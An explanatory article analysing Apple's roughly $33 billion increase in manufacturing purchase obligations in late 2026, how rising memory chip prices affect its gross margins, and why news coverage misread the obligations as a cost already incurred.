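# Apple's $33 billion rise in manufacturing commitments and the 2026 memory price surge

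## What Apple reported in November 2026

In early November 2026 Apple disclosed that its manufacturing purchase obligations had grown by about $33 billion in three months. These obligations are outstanding commitments to buy components and assembly from suppliers and contract manufacturers. Apple had not yet spent the $33 billion, and none of it had yet reduced the company's profit. A worldwide shortage of memory chips had raised the price of some of the parts on order, and news coverage soon wrongly reported that memory had added $33 billion to Apple's manufacturing bill.

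### The results, the call and the headline

Apple's earnings call on November 2, on which executives presented the quarter's results and took questions from financial analysts, was John Ternus's first as chief executive. Ternus, previously head of hardware engineering, took over on September 1 from Tim Cook, who had led Apple for 15 years and announced his retirement in April. When Cook held his last earnings call at the end of July, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) was already cautioning that rising memory costs could trouble Apple in the coming quarters.

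Apple (2026) reported revenue of $114.5 billion for its fiscal fourth quarter, which ended on September 26, up 12% from a year earlier. Analysts had expected about $113.4 billion, according to MacDailyNews (2026), and earnings per share of $2.10 also beat their estimate of $1.99. The iPhone brought in half of the revenue. Ternus opened the earnings call with the year's records and new products, including the folding iPhone Duo and a rebuilt voice assistant, Siri AI, according to the transcript in *Hello, everyone, it's John* (Snell, 2026).

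Gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the cost of goods and services sold, was 47.9% in the September quarter. Herrera (2026), in *Apple outpaces sales expectations*, compared that with 47.2% a year earlier and 50.1% in the June quarter. Import tariff refunds raised the September figure by about one percentage point and the June figure by about two. Without the refunds, gross margin fell from roughly 48.1% in the June quarter to 46.9% in the September quarter.

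Ternus called the pricing of memory "unprecedented" and said Apple expected to pay still more in the December quarter, the holiday season that opens its fiscal 2027, and more again after that. He also said Apple had increased its purchase obligations for manufacturing by $33 billion in the last quarter, according to Snell's *He admit it!* (2026). Apple presented its buying as a precaution, and CNA's *Apple forecasts margin drop in holiday quarter as rising memory costs bite* (2026) reports that the company had taken steps to lock in supplies.

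Kevan Parekh, the chief financial officer, forecast a gross margin of 45% to 46% for the December quarter, with memory behind most of the decline. That is about one to two points below the underlying margin of 46.9%, which excludes a tariff refund. The drop from the reported 47.9% is about two to three points, but that comparison is less useful because, as Snell pointed out, Apple will have no tariff refund this time.

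The next day, Apple filed its annual report (Form 10-K), which listed manufacturing purchase obligations of $89.7 billion as of September 26. In *What Does Apple Do?*, Sean (2026) compared this with the $57.0 billion Apple had reported for June 27 and calculated a rise of $32.7 billion, which Ternus had rounded to $33 billion.

On the same day, November 3, Tom's Hardware published *Apple faces unprecedented memory cost increases as RAM prices continue to surge*, with a headline that continued "manufacturing bill" "climbs by $33 billion". Tom's Hardware repeated the claim in the article, writing that the rise had come "in just a few months". A reader would naturally take a bill to be due now. Even careful coverage used the word. Snell correctly described the $33 billion as purchase obligations, then called it "a lot of bill inflation" in the next sentence.

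### The share price

Apple's shares fell 1.8% on November 2 before the results came out, closing at $338.32. MacDailyNews's live notes show that the price had barely changed by 5:17 pm Eastern time, at $338.81, when the results were public and the call had been running for a quarter of an hour. The shares began to fall later in the call. They dropped by as much as 4% in after-hours trading, then recovered to a loss of 2.2% by the time Herrera reported on them.

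After a brief recovery, the shares were again down about 4%, near $325, before the market opened on November 3, a drop that would have cut more than $170 billion from Apple's $4.94 trillion market value, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple shares slide as higher memory costs fuel margin concerns* (2026). The stock was already expensive, at nearly 35 times the earnings expected over the next year, compared with about 23 times for Microsoft and 18 for Alphabet. Investors were therefore paying for profit growth that a falling margin would put in doubt.

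Memory was probably the main reason for the fall, though its effect on the share price cannot be isolated. Analysts had expected a December-quarter margin of about 47% (MacDailyNews, *Despite posting record earnings, Apple stock swoons*, 2026), and Apple's forecast was one to two points lower. On the same call, Apple forecast growth of 8% to 9% for services such as iCloud and the App Store, below the 10.7% analysts had expected, according to Reuters figures collected in Tsai's *Apple’s Q4 2026 Results* (2026). The cost of running Siri AI was also about to reduce margins. However, Apple's forecast of 7% to 10% growth in total revenue was better than analysts had expected. The loss of $170 billion therefore measures investors' reaction to the forecasts as a whole and has no arithmetical connection with the $33 billion.

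### Memory chips and their prices

Apple's devices use two kinds of memory. DRAM, the "RAM" on a specification sheet, holds the apps and data in use while a device is running. It stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep renewing it, and the contents are lost when the power goes off. NAND flash stores photos, apps and the operating system. It traps charge behind an insulating layer, where the charge stays for years without power. A phone with 12 gigabytes of memory and 256 gigabytes of storage has 12 gigabytes of DRAM and 256 of NAND flash.

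High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of several DRAM chips stacked on top of one another and connected vertically through the silicon. The stack sits right beside an AI processor, which can draw data from it much faster than from separate chips on a circuit board. Most HBM ends up in data centers, but it matters to phone companies because Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it and most of the world's ordinary DRAM. All three also make NAND flash, competing with Kioxia of Japan and Sandisk of the United States, among others. Production capacity used for HBM is not available for phone memory, and new factories take years to build. Tom's Hardware therefore blamed demand from AI for the shortage.

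These chips sell at either contract or spot prices. Large buyers agree a contract price with a memory maker for a quarter or longer. Smaller manufacturers and traders buy on the open market at the spot price, which is the price for immediate delivery. Spot prices can jump within days, but contract prices change only when buyer and seller next negotiate, so they tend to rise and fall later. A buyer of Apple's size depends on contracts, so a doubling of the spot price in a given month is weak evidence of what Apple paid for memory that month. Buyers who fear running short can also sign a long-term supply agreement, which commits both sides to volumes, and sometimes to prices, for several years.

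### From a promise to a cost

Apple designs its devices but outsources most of the manufacturing to partners in mainland China, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam. It buys many of the components itself and sells them to the companies that assemble its products. By Sean's reading of the accounts, those manufacturers and other suppliers owed Apple $39.9 billion at the end of September, up from $33.2 billion a year earlier, and two of them owed 72% of it. Apple does not count these component sales as revenue. The price of each component comes back to Apple in the price of the finished device.

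So a memory chip passes through Apple's books in stages:

1. Apple commits to buy the chip. Its manufacturing purchase obligations rise. Its profit does not change.
2. The memory maker delivers. If Apple keeps the chip in stock, the chip counts as inventory, which is an asset. Apple's stock of components stood at $10.4 billion at the end of September, up from $2.1 billion a year before, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Apple, Adding It Up*, noted.
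3. An assembler builds the chip into an iPhone, and Apple takes the finished phone.
4. A customer buys the phone. Only now does the price of the chip enter cost of sales, which is what the goods and services sold in a period cost Apple to provide.

Months can pass between the first stage and the last, so Apple could keep selling devices with memory it had bought at lower prices while the market price climbed. BNN Bloomberg reported that this advantage would shrink over time.

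Apple's cost of sales for the September quarter was $59.7 billion, with $52.1 billion for products and $7.6 billion for services. Revenue was $114.5 billion, which left a gross margin of $54.8 billion, or 47.9% of revenue. *Apple Reports Q4 2026 Revenue of $114.5 Billion* (Voorhees, 2026) gives the same dollar figure. Apple pays for research, advertising, head office salaries and taxes out of this margin.

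To see how memory prices affect gross margin, suppose a phone sells for $1,000 and costs $500 to provide, including $50 for memory. The gross margin is 50%. If the price of memory triples to $150, the phone costs $600 to provide, and the margin falls to 40% if the selling price stays the same.

| | Shop price | Cost of sales | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | $1,000 | $500 | $500 | 50% |
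| Memory triples, same shop price | $1,000 | $600 | $400 | 40% |
| Shop price up by $100 | $1,100 | $600 | $500 | 45.5% |
| Shop price up by $200 | $1,200 | $600 | $600 | 50% |

In the third row, the seller passes on every dollar of the extra cost and earns as much per phone as before, but reports a lower margin because the same profit is a smaller part of a higher price. To get back to a 50% margin, the seller would have to raise the price by twice the extra cost. Apple raised many prices in June, so a decline in its gross margin does not directly measure how much profit it lost to memory costs.

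Suppose next that in September the company orders memory at the new price of $150 per phone, for a million phones that it will sell in the spring. Its purchase obligations rise by $150 million that day, but its cost of sales for the September quarter does not change.

The same arithmetic shows that the $33 billion was not a "manufacturing bill" for the September quarter. An extra cost of that size would have cut the gross margin by about 29 percentage points on revenue of $114.5 billion. The margin fell by only 2.2 points from the previous quarter, partly because the tariff refund was smaller.

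### Where the evidence comes from

Apple does not publish what it pays for memory, so any estimate has to combine several kinds of evidence. Its filings give the total it has committed to suppliers on a given date, but do not separate memory from other components and assembly. Its accounts record the cost of products already sold, and executives' comments on earnings calls are the best guide to how much of a change in margin they attribute to memory. Market researchers survey contract and spot prices across the industry, which may differ from what Apple pays. The financial results of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron show what they earn from all their customers and help test whether AI data centers caused the shortage. For a single device, analysts estimate the bill of materials, the cost of all its parts, by identifying the components and assuming a price for each. Retail prices and sales figures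 help show how much of the increase in memory costs customers have borne. Forecasts, the weakest evidence, address how long the increase will last.

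## What the $33 billion measures

### What Apple counts as an obligation

Apple's filings list manufacturing purchase obligations in the section on cash, alongside dividends and share buybacks. According to Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the three months to June 27, these obligations cover both the work of outsourcing partners, who make subassemblies and assemble and test finished products, and the individual components Apple buys from a wide variety of suppliers. Memory is only part of the total, which also includes processors, displays, cameras, batteries and the cost of assembling phones.

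Apple does not disclose how much of the manufacturing total it could cancel, postpone or renegotiate if sales fell, or what that would cost. It describes a separate group, "other purchase obligations", as mainly noncancelable. That group stood at $29.3 billion in June and includes certain supplier arrangements, licensed content, distribution rights and manufacturing equipment. Apple lists both groups among its contractual cash requirements, but it does not call the manufacturing obligations noncancelable. The manufacturing total is best read as the value of outstanding orders, some of which Apple may be able to change.

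An order leaves the total when the supplier delivers. Apple then records what it owes the supplier in accounts payable ($64.5 billion at the end of June), and the part's cost eventually enters cost of sales. If Apple sells the part to an assembler at a gain, that gain reduces cost of sales when a customer buys the finished device.

### The two totals

The June figures below come from the quarterly report, and the September figures from the annual report as Sean gives them.

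| | June 27, 2026 | September 26, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, payable within 12 months | $56.2 billion | $82.7 billion | +$26.5 billion |
| Manufacturing, payable later | $0.8 billion | $7.0 billion | +$6.2 billion |
| **Manufacturing, total** | **$57.0 billion** | **$89.7 billion** | **+$32.7 billion** |
| Other purchase obligations | $29.3 billion | $27.3 billion | −$2.0 billion |

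Each total is a balance on one day, like the balance of a bank account. It changes as follows:

*closing obligations = opening obligations + new orders + price changes on existing orders − deliveries − cancellations*

Apple publishes only the opening and closing balances, not the orders and deliveries in between. Both can be roughly estimated from the cost of the products Apple sold in the September quarter, which was $52.1 billion. If deliveries were worth about the same, suppliers filled most of the orders outstanding in June over the summer, and Apple placed about $85 billion of new ones. Most of the $89.7 billion would then be orders no more than three months old, at whatever prices Apple could get that summer.

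Apple's products cost it about $216 billion in fiscal 2026, or an average of $18 billion a month. At that rate, the June obligations covered a little over three months of product costs, and the September obligations covered five. Apple orders parts a few months ahead and keeps renewing the orders, so the obligations "payable within 12 months" did not cover a full year's worth of parts.

### Why it cannot be a bill

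Higher memory prices could not have added $33 billion to Apple's costs in the September quarter, because gross margin fell far too little. If they had, Apple's products would have cost only $19 billion without the increase, even though Apple sold more than in the June quarter, when its products cost $47.2 billion.

Product costs actually rose by $4.9 billion from one quarter to the next. That figure covers every cause: higher sales, a different mix of devices, a smaller tariff refund and more expensive memory.

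The $33 billion is also not an annual cost increase, although it would be a plausible one, at about 15% of fiscal 2026 product costs. A company that orders parts five months ahead instead of three has larger obligations even if the price of each part stays the same.

### What Ternus said and what the headline made of it

Reports of the November 2 call agree on the number and the period but differ on the reason for the increase. Snell quotes Ternus directly on memory prices but only paraphrases the $33 billion figure. The claim that the memory crisis is driving the increase is Snell's own conclusion.

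MacDailyNews' *Apple boosts manufacturing purchase obligations by $33 billion to secure memory supply* (2026) reports a different emphasis from Ternus, that Apple was working to lock in memory supply. A Chinese summary of the call by the news agency Cailian Press, republished in 中金在线's *苹果财报会实录* (2026), mentions the increase right after saying that Apple was building up its inventory. Locking in supply and building up inventory both concern quantity, and rising prices give a buyer a good reason to do either. Ternus could therefore connect the $33 billion with memory without meaning that memory had become $33 billion more expensive.

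The Tom's Hardware headline presented orders as a bill. It also put the $33 billion right after a reference to surging RAM prices, which gave the impression that memory accounted for the whole amount. The article's opening does not fit this reading. In the passage Tsai excerpts, its author, Newton Gitonga, cites Reuters as saying that Apple *expects* to pay more for memory in the December quarter.

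The same site had described the figure better in August. Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, compared what large technology companies had promised to buy, with Apple at $57 billion and Google at $811 billion. Apple's figure is its June total for manufacturing obligations, so "commit" is the right verb, although the same headline also called Google's total a "spending surge".

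In specialist coverage, Sean reports the obligations accurately and separates them from spending, but mistakenly sums them up as "the memory cheque is signed". Apple's total has no separate line for memory, so nobody outside the company can tell from it how much Apple committed to memory.

### What the due dates rule out

Apple's only breakdown separates payments due within a year from those due later, and it is more useful than it looks.

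Apple must have made some longer commitments during the summer, or added to the few it had. Between June and September, the amount payable after more than a year grew almost ninefold, from $0.8 billion to $7.0 billion, and its share of the total rose from 1.4% to 7.8%. Higher prices alone would have left the timing of the payments roughly the same, and no plausible price increase could have raised the longer-term amount that much if the orders hadn't changed.

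MacDailyNews commented that Apple was "smartly turning to longer-term supply agreements" for memory. Apple has not confirmed this, but the due dates give the claim some support. Shilov reported in *Micron inks long-term supply agreements worth $100 billion* (2026) that other large memory buyers had already committed to such agreements by late June.

The due dates also limit how much of the rise this explanation can cover. About $26.5 billion of the rise, or 81%, is payable within a year. A contract that secured memory for three or five years, with firm quantities and prices, would put most of its value beyond the first year. At most $6.2 billion of the increase fits that description. Apple may have signed larger agreements that leave quantities or prices open, but much of their value might not appear in the total. The September figure consists mostly of orders for the coming year, so an explanation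 of the rise has to account for the growth in those orders.

### The season and the new products

Some of the increase would have happened without a memory shortage. New iPhones go on sale in September, and Apple usually sells the most in the holiday quarter. The main build-up of parts starts after late June and is still under way in late September.

Apple's cash flow statements show roughly how large this yearly swing is, because they track what assemblers owe Apple for parts it has sold them. That debt fell by $13.6 billion between late September 2024 and late June 2025, and by $5.7 billion over the same months a year later, as assemblers used up the parts for one holiday season and had not yet received those for the next. Over the summer of 2026 it rose by $12.4 billion, from $27.5 billion to $39.9 billion. Apple's accounts payable followed the same pattern, falling by $18.5 billion and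 then by $5.2 billion in the two nine-month periods.

These amounts are for parts that suppliers had already delivered, so subtracting them from the $32.7 billion would be wrong. But they show that swings of more than $10 billion between June and September are ordinary for a company of Apple's size. Attributing the whole increase to memory assumes that seasonal orders added nothing, which is very unlikely.

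Demand had also been stronger than Apple had planned for, and a company in that position orders more parts and orders them earlier. In the June quarter, iPhone revenue rose 22% from a year earlier and Mac revenue rose 29%. At the end of July, Cook told analysts that Apple had underestimated demand for both, had been pulling supply forward, and would be "scrambling on the supply side" in the September quarter, according to Supply Chain Dive.

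Apple was also launching new products. The iPhone Duo came out in September, with demand well above supply. In the call transcript published by 中金在线, Ternus also listed a MacBook Pro with a touchscreen, a new iMac, an iPad mini with an OLED display and several devices for the home. Apple introduced some of these only in October, so on September 26 it would have had parts on order for products it had not yet announced or sold.

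Sales growth cannot explain the whole increase. Manufacturing obligations rose by 57% in three months, while Apple forecast revenue growth of 7% to 10% over the previous year for the December quarter. The seasonal swing may be very large, or Apple may also have been paying more for each part or ordering further ahead than usual. The growth in Apple's component inventory points to the last two explanations. Most of that growth over the fiscal year had come by late June, when the inventory stood at $7.6 billion and the holiday build-up had not yet begun. Inventory of finished goods hardly changed between September 2025 and June, so Apple was holding more parts, or more expensive ones, well before it had more devices to sell.

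### Processors and the Broadcom agreement

In its June-quarter report, Apple said that advanced semiconductors, as well as memory (NAND flash and DRAM), faced supply constraints and rising costs, and that it expected these trends to intensify. Cook's main complaint in July was that the most advanced chip factories had too little capacity to make all the processors Apple needed to meet demand.

TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, makes Apple's newest processors, the A20 Pro for iPhones and the M6 for Macs, on a new 2-nanometer process. Manufacturing purchase obligations include orders for these chips as well as for memory, so a first holiday season with two new processors could have added billions of dollars to the September total. By November, the processor shortage was easing. Sabih Khan, Apple's chief operating officer, said on the call that production on the new process had taken pressure off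 the older ones, while memory was still a problem, according to Snell. This makes memory the likelier reason for unusually large precautionary orders at the end of September, though it doesn't show how much Apple ordered of either.

Another possible explanation is an agreement with Broadcom, a longtime Apple supplier. Supply Chain Dive describes a multiyear deal for custom chips made in the United States, covering several generations of Apple products, with an expected value of more than $30 billion, close to the $33 billion rise. The deal was public by the beginning of August, about five weeks into the September quarter. The timing fits if Apple signed it in July, but any firm commitment made before June 27 was already in the June figures and cannot account for a later rise.

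The due dates do not fit a $30 billion multi-year commitment. Spread evenly over five years, for example, it would make $6 billion payable in the first year and $24 billion after that. Apple's manufacturing obligations payable after more than a year came to only $7.0 billion in September, across all suppliers.

Apple's other purchase obligations, which include long supplier arrangements, are too small to include the whole Broadcom deal. They fell by $2.0 billion over the summer, to $27.3 billion in September. The unconditional purchase obligations in the June accounts are also too small. They total $27.6 billion and cover firm commitments with more than a year to run, including licensed content and distribution rights, with payments stretching beyond 2030.

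So Apple had probably not recorded the deal's full value anywhere. The most likely reason is that "expected to top $30 billion" is a forecast of what Apple will buy over the life of the agreement, and that only orders it has already placed count as obligations. Some of those orders may be in the September total, but they are unlikely to account for much of the rise.

### How much of it is memory?

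An example shows why the two totals cannot settle this. Suppose that the June obligations consisted of $12 billion for memory and $44.2 billion for other parts and assembly, all payable within a year, plus $0.8 billion payable later. The $12 billion is hypothetical because Apple does not publish the real amount. From that starting point, very different events over the summer could lead to the same $89.7 billion.

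| | Memory, within a year | Other parts and assembly, within a year | Payable later | Total | Memory's share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | $12.0 billion | $44.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $57.0 billion | |
| Price alone | $44.7 billion | $44.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $89.7 billion | 100% |
| Volume and contract length | $17.7 billion | $65.0 billion | $7.0 billion | $89.7 billion | 36% |
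| Some of each | $30.0 billion | $52.7 billion | $7.0 billion | $89.7 billion | 74% |

If price alone explains the rise, Apple orders as many chips as before, and each one costs 3.7 times as much as in June. The multiple depends heavily on how much of the June total was memory. It would be 2.6 if memory made up $20 billion, and 5.1 if it made up $8 billion. All of these are very large increases for a single quarter. A rise from price alone would also leave only $0.8 billion payable after a year, which contradicts Apple's figures.

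In the second case, all prices stay the same. Apple orders about 47% more of everything for the coming year, partly for the holidays and partly as a precaution, and adds $6.2 billion of memory orders for the year after. The result matches both of Apple's published figures. This case is not believable as a full account, because Apple reported that memory had become more expensive, but the purchase obligations alone could not disprove it.

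The last row combines the two. The price of memory doubles, Apple orders 25% more of it for the coming year, other orders grow by 19%, and the same $6.2 billion of memory is on order for later. This combination also matches the published figures, as would many others.

Even the share in the last column combines higher prices with larger orders. In the second case, memory accounts for 36% of the rise although its price has not moved, because Apple has ordered more of it. "Memory caused the increase" can therefore mean that Apple is paying more per chip, or that it has bought more chips in advance because it fears a shortage. Paying more per chip raises the cost of each phone. Buying in advance doesn't, but it protects Apple if prices keep rising and could hurt it if they fall.

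Memory is the most likely single source of the increase. Ternus brought up the $33 billion while discussing memory, processor shortages were easing, and the Broadcom deal does not fit the due dates. But part of the rise must come from a seasonal build-up and part from longer commitments, so attributing the full $33 billion to higher memory prices would certainly overstate their effect. A more exact estimate would need information that Apple does not disclose.

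### What Apple does not disclose

Apple does not break down its manufacturing obligations by component or supplier, or separate price from quantity. It does not say when the $7.0 billion payable after a year is due, so the money could be for a contract that runs a few months past September 2027 or for one that runs several years. It also does not explain how it values an order with a fixed quantity but a price that depends on the market at delivery. If Apple uses current prices, the total would rise with the market even when Apple ordered nothing new.

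The total may also count some memory twice. Apple orders memory from a chipmaker, sells it to an assembler and agrees to buy back the finished phone at a price that includes the memory. If Apple counts both its order to the chipmaker and the full price of its order to the assembler, the same chip is in the total twice, and a $50 increase in the chip's price adds $100 to the obligations. Apple may well remove the overlap before it reports the figure. It mentions both kinds of supplier in its description of the obligations but doesn't say whether it does this.

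The next quarterly report, due in early 2027, will help show how much of the rise was seasonal, because suppliers will have delivered most of the parts for the holidays by late December. If the obligations have fallen to around $60 billion, a large part of the $33 billion was probably the usual autumn peak. If they are still near $90 billion, higher prices and longer commitments will be the better explanation.

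## What memory has cost Apple so far

Higher memory prices left Apple's gross profit roughly $4 billion lower over the two quarters through September 2026 than it would have been at the March quarter's margin. Apple has not published this figure, but it follows from the margins Apple reported and how its executives explained them on earnings calls. Apple's memory costs rose by more than the fall in its margin suggests, because Apple partly offset the increase by using memory it had bought at lower prices, paying less for other parts and raising some of its own prices.

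### From "minimal impact" to "unprecedented"

On January 29, Cook told analysts that memory had "a minimal impact" on gross margin in the December 2025 quarter, according to the transcript in *This is Tim* (Snell, 2026). He expected "a bit more of an impact" in the March quarter and said that market prices for memory were rising significantly. Even so, Apple forecast a gross margin of 48% to 49%, compared with the 48.2% it had just reported. Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, said he was "pretty shocked" that Apple could manage it.

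Apple's warnings became stronger on April 30, when Cook said the company expected "significantly higher memory costs" in the June quarter and a growing impact after that, according to MacRumors' *Apple Expects 'Significantly Higher Memory Costs' in June Quarter and Beyond*. Apple's existing stock of memory was still offsetting part of the increase.

By July 30, Cook was calling the memory market "a hundred-year flood" to explain why Apple had raised prices. In the transcript in *One last time, this is Tim* (Snell, 2026), he also confirmed that Apple had paid significantly more for memory in the June quarter than in the March quarter, and said it would pay more again in the September quarter. *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the shares fell by as much as 8% that evening, though a processor shortage and a weak sales forecast also worried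 investors. Ternus made his "unprecedented" remark in November, and in *Apple’s new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over* (Herrera, 2026), he adds that memory "has put pressure on our prices".

All of these statements compare one quarter with the previous one, and none includes a dollar amount. Executives also have a motive to blame an industry-wide shortage for lower margins and higher prices. But their margin forecasts, which took memory into account, have been reliable and if anything cautious. Apple's margin was above the forecast range in the December 2025 and March quarters. Excluding tariff refunds, it was at the midpoint of the range in the June quarter and near the top in the September quarter.

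Without refunds, Apple's gross margin fell from 49.3% in the March quarter to 48.1% in the June quarter. In July, chief financial officer Kevan Parekh said memory explained "more than 100%" of the drop, meaning that memory alone lowered the margin by more than 1.2 points and other changes partly offset it. For example, memory could have lowered the margin by 2 points while savings elsewhere raised it by 0.8 points. Parekh did not give the actual split.

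### Margins without the tariff refunds

Tariff refunds hid part of the decline in Apple's margins. Apple had paid $1.1 billion in tariff-related costs in the September 2025 quarter and expected to pay another $1.4 billion in the next, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Q4 2025 Earnings Call Takeaways* (2025). Refunds received in 2026 raised its reported margins but were unrelated to what its devices cost to make that year. The reported margin for the June quarter was 50.1%, up 0.8 points from the March quarter, but without the refunds it would have fallen 1.2 points.

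| Quarter | Gross margin, reported | Gross margin, without refunds | Product margin, reported | Product margin, without refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 48.2% | 48.2% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| March 2026 | 49.3% | 49.3% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| June 2026 | 50.1% | 48.1% | 40.1% | about 37.4% |
| September 2026 | 47.9% | 46.9% | about 37.2% | about 35.8% |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 45% to 46% | 45% to 46% | | |

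The product margin is the gross margin on devices alone. It shows the effect of memory costs better than the total margin does, because devices contain the memory. In the March quarter, for instance, Apple's product margin fell by two points, but its total margin rose because services, which have a margin of about 76%, made up more of the revenue after the holidays. Some of the figures in the two product margin columns are calculated from Apple's revenue, costs and total margin.

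Apple rounds the effect of the refunds, so the underlying figures are slightly uncertain. Apple (2026) put the benefit at 11 cents a share for the June quarter and 5 cents for the September quarter. With about 14.6 billion shares and a tax rate of around 17%, that is roughly $1.9 billion and $0.9 billion before tax, or a little less than two points and one point of revenue, respectively. The underlying gross margin in the September quarter may therefore have been closer to 47.1% than to 46.9%, which would not change the overall pattern.

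Services brought in about 28% of revenue in each of the March, June and September quarters, so a shift between services and devices cannot explain the decline over that period. At the March margin of 49.3%, Apple would have earned about $1.3 billion more on its June-quarter revenue and $2.7 billion more on its September-quarter revenue, which together make up the $4 billion.

This is a cautious estimate because it starts from the March quarter, when Apple was already paying more for memory than before. The time of year doesn't explain the fall either. Product margin rose from 34.5% to 36.2% between the June and September quarters of 2025, but fell by about 1.6 points, excluding refunds, over the same months of 2026. *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026) also attributes the September quarter's fall in underlying margins to memory.

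### How old stock delays a price rise

An invented company shows how cheaper memory in stock delays a rise in costs.

The company sells 10 million devices a quarter at $500 each. Every device needs one memory module, and everything else in it costs $220. Modules have cost $30 for years, so the gross margin is 50%. The company keeps 8 million modules in stock, uses the oldest first and buys 10 million new ones each quarter. Then the market price rises to $60, $80 and $90 in three successive quarters.

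1. In the first quarter, the company uses up its 8 million old modules at $30 and needs only 2 million of the new ones at $60. Its average cost is $36.
2. At the start of the second quarter, everything in stock cost $60. The company uses those 8 million modules and 2 million at $80, for an average of $64.
3. In the third quarter, it uses 8 million modules at $80 and 2 million at $90. The average is $82.

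| | Market price | Average cost of modules used | Saving from older stock | Gross margin | Value of stock at end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | $30 | $30 | none | 50.0% | $240 million |
| First quarter | $60 | $36 | $240 million | 48.8% | $480 million |
| Second quarter | $80 | $64 | $160 million | 43.2% | $640 million |
| Third quarter | $90 | $82 | $80 million | 39.6% | $720 million |

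The market price doubles in the first quarter, but the margin falls by only 1.2 points. The margin falls most in the next quarter, when the market price is already rising more slowly. Even if the price then stayed at $90, the company's average cost would rise again in the fourth quarter, from $82 to $90, because it would have no $80 modules left.

Apple's inventory stood at $11.09 billion at the end of June, up 87% from $5.93 billion a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple CEO Tim Cook says the company is fighting 'a hundred-year flood'* (2026). That was enough for about 18.5 days of sales, measured at cost, compared with 10.7 days the year before. By the end of September, inventory had reached $14.5 billion, as Evans noted, or about 22 days of sales.

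Evans took the September figure as a sign that Apple was stocking up before product launches. That probably explains some of the growth since June, but inventory had already almost doubled in the nine months before that.

An inventory can rise in value while offering less protection from rising prices. Cook said in July that the benefit of older stock would shrink after the September quarter, and a Tom's Hardware article excerpted by Tsai in November described the cushion as "getting thinner". In the example, the company never holds more than 8 million modules, but their value triples because it keeps replacing cheap ones with expensive ones. Its saving depends on the gap between the current price and the price it paid, and that gap closes as the old modules run out.

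How long Apple's stock of components can shield it from higher memory prices depends on how much of that stock is memory, which Apple does not publish. In September it held $10.4 billion of components, equal to a fifth of its product costs that quarter, or roughly three weeks' worth. If most of that was memory, it could have covered Apple's memory needs for much longer.

Apple also used $5.46 billion in cash to build up its inventory in the nine months to June, Tom's Hardware reported from the company's cash flow statement. In the same period a year earlier, Apple had freed up $1.22 billion by running its inventory down. None of the cash spent on building up inventory had yet reduced Apple's profit.

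### What the December forecast implies

Apple forecasts a gross margin for the December quarter that is 0.9 to 1.9 points below the September quarter's underlying margin. It expects revenue to grow 7% to 10% from $143.8 billion a year earlier, to between $154 billion and $158 billion. On that revenue, the lower margin would reduce gross profit by $1.4 billion to $3.0 billion, less than a tenth of the $33 billion rise in purchase obligations.

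This range measures only the further decline after September, and holiday sales distort it. Holiday device purchases reduce services' share of Apple's revenue from about 28% to about 21%. Even if products and services each kept their September margins, that shift would lower Apple's gross margin from 46.9% to about 44.2%.

Apple's devices normally become more profitable during the holidays and make up for it, because Apple spreads its fixed costs over more sales and customers buy more of the expensive iPhones. In the December 2025 quarter, product margin rose by 4.5 percentage points and total gross margin rose by one point.

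The previous holiday quarter is a more useful comparison for the forecast, because memory had barely affected the margin then. If services keep a margin of about 76%, Apple's forecast implies a product margin of about 37% to 38%, down from 40.7% a year earlier. The difference amounts to roughly $3 billion to $5 billion in a single quarter on the $121 billion to $126 billion of devices Apple expects to sell.

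Memory is unlikely to account for exactly that amount. The 40.7% margin was unusually high, and Parekh said in January that strong iPhone sales had helped more than in a typical year. But Apple reached it despite paying about $1.4 billion in tariffs. If it pays less in tariffs this time, memory and other costs must be taking up more of the margin than the comparison shows.

Apple's forecasts still imply a gross profit of $69 billion to $73 billion, compared with $69.3 billion a year earlier, in its best quarter ever. Sales would be higher, but Apple would keep a smaller share of them as gross profit.

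### Siri AI and other causes

According to Herrera, Apple attributed the forecast drop to memory and to the cost of ramping up Siri AI. Snell wrote that the drop was "all due to memory prices", but also quoted Parekh describing two ways the new assistant will affect gross margin.

The first is the cost of computing for Siri AI, which handles some requests on the device and sends others to data centers. Apple will include the data center costs in its cost of sales for services. In July, Cook said that it was too early for a complete plan for these costs, but that heavy users would be able to pay for a larger iCloud+ subscription.

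The second is a matter of timing. Apple treats part of the price of a device as payment for the services that come with it, such as Maps and iCloud, and records that part as revenue gradually over the life of the device. From the December quarter, it is adding Siri AI to those services, so it will defer more revenue at the time of sale. Suppose a phone sells for $1,000 and costs $625 to provide, for a margin of 37.5%. If Apple defers another $10, it initially records $990 and the margin falls to 36.9%, even though the customer has already paid the $10.

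Parekh did not put a figure on either effect in the explanation Snell quotes. By a rough calculation, cloud costs would have to rise by about $1.1 billion in one quarter to account for half of the expected fall in gross margin at the midpoint of the forecast. That is about 14% of Apple's total cost of sales for services in the September quarter, which was $7.6 billion. Such an increase from one feature is possible but would be large for an assistant still in beta and available in only a few languages. Deferred revenue could matter as much. If Apple deferred another 1% of its device revenue, its total gross margin would fall by about 0.4 points.

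New products may also be reducing the margin. Parekh, Apple's finance chief, said in January that the costs of newly launched products typically weigh on the holiday quarter. The technology writer Michael Parekh (2026; no relation) noted in *AI* that the iPhone Duo reached buyers almost a month after the September quarter ended. The December quarter is therefore the first to include its costs. But Apple launched only the Pro versions of the iPhone 18 in September and is holding back the regular model until 2027, which should push more buyers toward expensive phones. The accounts do not show which effect is larger.

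Currency probably matters less than memory. A strong dollar reduces the value of Apple's foreign sales, but in July Kevan Parekh called its effect on gross margin minimal by comparison. The strong dollar has done more to slow the growth of services. Apple's services forecast fell short of analysts' expectations, but meeting them would have added only about $0.7 billion to revenue and little more than 0.1 points to the total margin.

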